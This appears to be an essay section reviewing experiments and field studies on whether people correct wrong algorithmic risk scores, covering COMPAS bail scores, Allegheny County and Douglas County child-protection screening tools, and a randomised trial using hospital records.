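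One set of experiments tested six ways of presenting a model's prediction. Seeing the prediction made people more accurate in almost every case, but they could not consistently judge the quality of the model's predictions or their own. In all but one case, they relied on the model equally whether it performed well or badly.

The other set, on defendants only, found that people's adjustments depended on the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than what a participant would have estimated without it, it influenced estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones, but there was no such difference when the prediction was lower. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the model's prediction for a Black defendant, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. If officials behave the same way, a score inflated by someone else's conviction will harm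 a Black defendant more than a white one.

Two experiments with COMPAS scores measured more directly how much a wrong score influences people. Both used profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each person's sex, race, age, charge and criminal record. In the first experiment, 225 online participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. People who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time and people who saw the real score were right 51.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. A written warning about possible racial bias, similar to one that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had recommended, made no clear difference either.

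In the second experiment, the researchers lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. Participants then gave their own scores for the same 40 people, averaging 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so participants' own scores moved by at least a third of that difference.

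These participants had little chance of correcting the scores. A profile listing a man's age, charge and convictions does not show whether he should score a 4 or a 7, and either score would look plausible. The Dutch probation officers who saw 34% instead of 39% faced much the same problem. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security, and the experiments support his argument for believable errors like these.

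### Wrong advice that people could check

In a few experiments, participants had the information they needed to find the right answer. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked people to look for cancers in mammograms, with computer prompts marking suspicious areas. Correct prompts reduced the number of missed cancers, but participants missed a large proportion of cancers when the prompts were wrong. In later experiments, where people searched for a range of masses, wrong prompts increased both misses and false alarms. The cancers were in the images, so these misses were real omission errors. However, a faint mass in breast tissue is much harder to recognise than a conviction dated to when the father was four years old.

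Professional knowledge helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People in a control group who saw no AI suggestions also made mistakes on the same questions, but significantly fewer.

Knowing a fact that the algorithm lacks does not guarantee better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), some participants knew an important attribute of each case that the AI did not. Showing them how confident the AI was helped them trust it at the right moments, but their final decisions hardly improved. The paper suggests this was probably because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, and one extra attribute may not have given people enough of an advantage.

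That explanation gives some reason to expect people to be better at correcting software faults. When a statistical model errs because the facts of a case conflict, a person will often find the case difficult too. But a failed database query is unrelated to the difficulty of the case, and it can lose five earlier referrals from a file that any hotline worker would find easy to read, as happened in Allegheny County.

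### Averaging a fact with a score

Someone who has a decisive fact can still use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports three online experiments on people who may know something an algorithm does not. In the first, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's forecasts to help them. They tended to take a weighted average:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

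They kept w about the same whether or not they had valuable information of their own, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

The invented assault example shows how this could affect a risk score. The formula puts the paralysed man's risk at 57%, but his probation officer, who knows about the car crash, thinks it is 2%. If the officer gives the two estimates equal weight, the result is 29.5%, which is still absurd. The officer should have ignored the formula. In the next case, the officer has no special information, guesses 50%, and sees a score of 30%. Equal weighting gives 40%, but the officer should have mostly followed the formula because it is probably the better guide.

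An officer like this has noticed the absurd error but corrected only half of it. How much that matters depends on where the probation service sets its threshold for intensive supervision. If the threshold is 50%, an estimate of 29.5% is low enough for the man to avoid it, but at 25% he is supervised intensively anyway.

Two changes reduced prediction error in the later experiments. Telling people which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced it by 25%. Encouraging people to stop averaging, and to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm, reduced it by 34%. The first change is easy to make. If the list of inputs had no entry for physical health, the probation officer would know that the formula could not account for the paralysis. But the list would not reveal a wrong entry, such as a stranger's conviction under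 "prior convictions", unless the screen also showed the values.

People seem to do better when the extra information is simple. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments on broken-leg cues in forecasting, such as news of a supply shortage. In a 1998 experiment, business students forecast a series of numbers after hearing rumours about its direction. They used the true rumours well and quickly identified the false ones, though a false rumour made them briefly discount the next true one. In other experiments the extra information was itself a number, and people used it less well than they could have, especially when its relationship to the outcome was not a straight line. A caseworker who knows that the father is in jail does not have to work out a numerical relationship of this kind.

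### Easy mistakes and later trust

Some early experiments tested whether foolish mistakes reduce users' trust in a tool. Participants used an automated aid for spotting targets in images, and its errors undermined trust when they occurred on trials people found easy.

A newer experiment found little sign of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

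The sample was large enough that a gap of five cents or more is unlikely. In two earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite, however, people rated a model as less accurate after it failed at something easy. In the new experiment's questionnaire, easy failures also lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more. Foolish mistakes may therefore damage people's opinion of a tool more than their use of it.

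Before bidding, the participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which a call screener doesn't have. If the screener remembers the absurd score of 19 and forgets forty sensible scores, the effect on later trust could be larger than in the experiment.

People also need to find out when a tool was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants received feedback on an overconfident AI. In a model fitted to their behaviour, the learning rate for trust was 0.46 after the AI made a mistake and 0.29 after it was right, so their trust changed more after a confident error than after a correct answer. Dutch probation officers often never learned whether a client had reoffended, so they got little feedback of this kind.

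### A trial that used hospital records

No child was at risk in these experiments, and the participants had no supervisor or queue of other calls. *Better Together?* reports a randomised trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran with real child protection teams. Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen part of the sample of 4,681, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home. The score used only past child protection records, which the teams could already read. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

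In the main result, hospital visits for injuries fell by six percentage points, or 29%, among the children whose teams had access to the score. These figures imply a drop from about 21% to 15%. A broader index of harm, which included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors, fell by 0.06 standard deviations. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not simply those with high scores. The children they investigated had more reported injuries and more past harm than those investigated without the score, and the children they screened out went on to suffer less harm. Judging by the teams' written notes, this may be because workers with a score paid more attention to new details in the call, to every child in the report and to which adult had custody. The improvement was concentrated in complicated reports.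 Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation.

Custody and the details of the call can expose an absurd score. In the Douglas County transcripts, one team rejected a score because it counted a parent the child did not stay with overnight. A team that routinely asks who has custody is more likely to notice such an error. However, the trial did not include scores known to be wrong, so it cannot show how many of these errors the teams caught.

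The size of the effect calls for some caution. Teams investigated about 30 of every 100 reports in both groups, so to prevent six more injuries per 100 children, every five investigations would have to prevent one more injury than five in the comparison group. That is a lot to expect from better targeting, and the true effect may be smaller, although even half the reported effect would be a substantial benefit.

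Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. Even under assumptions favourable to the algorithm, teams that saw the scores compared well with it on harm to children, though the estimates are imprecise. They found that workers could identify which children with high scores were unlikely to come to harm, so a stricter rule requiring an investigation above some score would probably not have helped. This is better evidence for sound overrides than the Allegheny fault, because it includes harm recorded outside the child protection agency.

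Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman's trial in Douglas County tested a similar tool. Grimon and Mills say their study complements that trial by examining equity and outside data on children's health, and by using a different method of randomisation to follow effects over a longer period. The timing of the score may also matter. Douglas County teams opened it after reaching a provisional decision, too late for it to influence what they looked up or asked about, and the transcripts contain only two changed decisions.

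### Allegheny County before and after the tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions in Allegheny County before and after the launch of its screening tool. It covers 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, mostly for neglect, in which workers could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, workers screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. This gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about half, though this result was significant only at the 10% level when the analysis included a comparison group.

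They then counted two kinds of apparent mistake. In a false negative, workers screened out a referral, but a child in the family entered foster care within six months. In a false positive, workers screened in a referral, but investigators confirmed no allegation.

| Share of referrals | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, white children | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| False negatives, Black children | 3.0% | 2.7% |
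| False positives, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| False positives, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

False negatives fell only among families with the highest scores. False positives, under a second definition that counted investigations with no removal within six months, rose in that group and fell among the rest. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that families gained overall, because leaving a child in serious danger is usually worse than an unnecessary visit. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county on other projects.

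They attribute much of the benefit to the high-risk protocol, under which the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception. If they are right, the benefit came largely from making workers follow the score more often. Overrides may also have had good results, but this is not evidence that they did.

The scoring fault makes this explanation less certain. Rittenhouse and colleagues say in a footnote that the shown scores were generally close to the correct ones, which is reasonable, and that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. The latter claim conflicts with the 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which most of the displayed scores were wrong and most of the mandatory labels that should have appeared were missing. The county fixed the fault only seven months before the data end, so for much of the period after launch, most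 of the families who should have triggered the default probably did not. Something other than the protocol may therefore explain much of the improvement.

### A reversed result about accuracy

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions workers made in Allegheny County with the decisions that would have resulted from using the score alone. The original dataset contained some wrong identification numbers for children and did not reliably mark families with active cases, so the county later sent them a corrected one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

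| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in screening, score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap in screening, workers with score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding on race held up, with a gap in workers' decisions about 11 points smaller than the score alone would have produced. But the finding on accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show whether the tool or the workers are more accurate.

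A modest change in the data was enough to reverse the result. Under the override formula, the change in accuracy equals r(2p − 1), where r is the share of decisions that workers override and p is the share of overrides that are right. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. If workers overrode the score-only rule for 40% of children, the original loss of 4.5 points would mean that 44% of their overrides were right, and the corrected gain of two points would mean that 52.5% were.

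Accuracy is also a poor measure when the outcome is uncommon. If 10% of children enter foster care, an agency that never investigated anyone could be right 90% of the time. The score-only rule amounts to investigating every child the tool labelled high risk, which was 58% of children in the corrected data, while workers investigated about 47%. Some of the difference in accuracy, and perhaps in racial gaps, may reflect these different investigation rates.

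The two Allegheny studies' findings on race are compatible because they make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers with a tool to workers without one, while Stapleton and colleagues compare workers with a tool to the tool alone. Workers with the score could do better than both unaided workers and the tool alone. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the corrected data, the racial gap in screening was 7.8 points before the launch and 7.1 afterwards, a much smaller fall than the 3.3 points in the later study. The later study covered more years, counted referrals instead of children, and found that the overall gap widened again after the initial drop.

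### Harm that nobody records

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which children came to harm, and a child protection agency learns about harm mainly by investigating. In a hypothetical group of 100 children in serious danger, workers investigate 60 and remove 45. They screen out the other 40, and within six months new reports lead to the removal of six. The agency's records show 45 correct decisions to investigate and six misses, an apparent miss rate of 12% (6 of 51). Workers actually missed 40 of the 100 children. The other 34 also suffered harm, but nobody reported them again, so their cases appear in the data as correct decisions to screen out.

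The problem also affects false positives. If an investigator arranges treatment for a mother's addiction and her children can then safely stay at home, the investigation may appear unnecessary in the data. Stapleton and colleagues warn about this, and Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that children can benefit from an investigation that does not end in foster care.

Comparing overrides with agreements can therefore make either look good. Suppose a worker screens in a family with a wrongly low score, and the investigator finds a serious problem, which confirms the override. If another worker accepts the same low score and closes the report, the records may not show the mistake. A researcher who looks only at recorded outcomes would see that the first worker corrected the score but miss that the second should have.

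Hospital records are a partial solution, because doctors record a broken arm whether or not the family is under investigation. But these records miss neglect that leaves no injury and injuries that parents hide. An investigator may also send a child to a doctor who then finds an injury that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The trial by Grimon and Mills reduces this last problem, since both groups were investigated at the same overall rate.

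### Judges and bail scores

In bail decisions, the outcome of release is unknown for every defendant the judge detains. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining the other 200. A judge detains 100 of the 800 and releases 50 of the 200. If 15 of those 50 miss court, the judge was right in 35 of the 50 lenient overrides, or 70%. Nobody can do the same calculation for the 100 strict overrides, because those defendants were in jail on the day of their hearing.

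Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing figure by comparing judges who receive cases at random, and whose defendants are therefore alike on average. In a hypothetical example, Judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. Judge B releases 70, and 10 miss court. If Judge A would also have released everyone Judge B releases, the 20 extra people Judge A releases account for eight missed hearings, a rate of 40%.

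Now suppose the tool had recommended releasing all 20. Judge B's detentions are then overrides with r = 0.2 and p = 0.4, and they change accuracy by

0.2 × (2 × 0.4 − 1) = −0.04

or a loss of four percentage points. If a missed hearing is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary detention, they may still be worthwhile. The method breaks down if courts do not assign cases at random, or if Judge B releases some people whom Judge A would detain. Allegheny County does not appear to assign call screeners at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues could give only a range for the part of the racial gap that differences in children's later risk do not explain.

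The evidence on real judges is mixed. Grimon and Mills cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang both as research that raises concerns about questionable overrides and as evidence that skilled people can improve on an algorithm by considering a defendant's mental health, addictions and finances. Both can be true if only some judges use such information well. Grimon and Mills also cite Albright's finding that judges who override bail scores can be less lenient towards Black defendants, which resembles the results of Green and Chen's experiments.

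Mental health and finances are relevant to bail, but few judges would agree on exactly how much they matter. This makes them more like the example of the grandmother who moved in than Meehl's broken leg. An error would be clearly absurd if a man received a high score because he had missed three hearings, when his lawyer could prove with one document that another county was holding him in jail on all three dates.

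Rittenhouse and colleagues point to later work by Albright showing that a recommendation can affect decisions differently from a prediction alone. A judge who departs from a recommendation to release someone has to take responsibility for that choice in a way that a judge who sees only a risk score of 3 out of 6 does not. Results from one kind of system may therefore not apply well to the other.

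### What an average can hide

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with a tool that is right 80% of the time, and 20 of the tool's mistakes are absurd errors. Workers correct 18 of the 20. They also override the tool in 1,000 ordinary cases and are right in 450 of them. In total they correct 468 mistakes and turn 550 correct decisions into wrong ones, so accuracy falls by 0.82 percentage points. A researcher would correctly report that the overrides made decisions worse on average.

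If the workers had caught none of the absurd errors, accuracy would have fallen by one percentage point. The difference between almost perfect detection and none is only 0.18 points. With 10,000 decisions, chance could easily move the measured accuracy by 0.4 points or more, so the study could not distinguish the two.

People can miss absurd errors even when average results are good. If one score in 500 in the hospital trial was absurd, the sample contained about nine such scores, and the teams had access to only some of them. The teams could have missed every one without noticeably changing the 29% fall in injuries. Similarly, a drop in false negatives across Allegheny County does not show that workers noticed when a score belonged to the wrong family.

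To measure whether workers catch absurd errors, researchers need a list of scores known to be wrong and a record of what the worker knew at the time. The Allegheny fault provided such a list by accident, but it included very few wrongly applied mandatory labels. Green would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool. An agency could meet that requirement with a study of average accuracy and still not know whether its staff would notice an absurd error, such as a record showing that a four-year-old had been convicted of assault.
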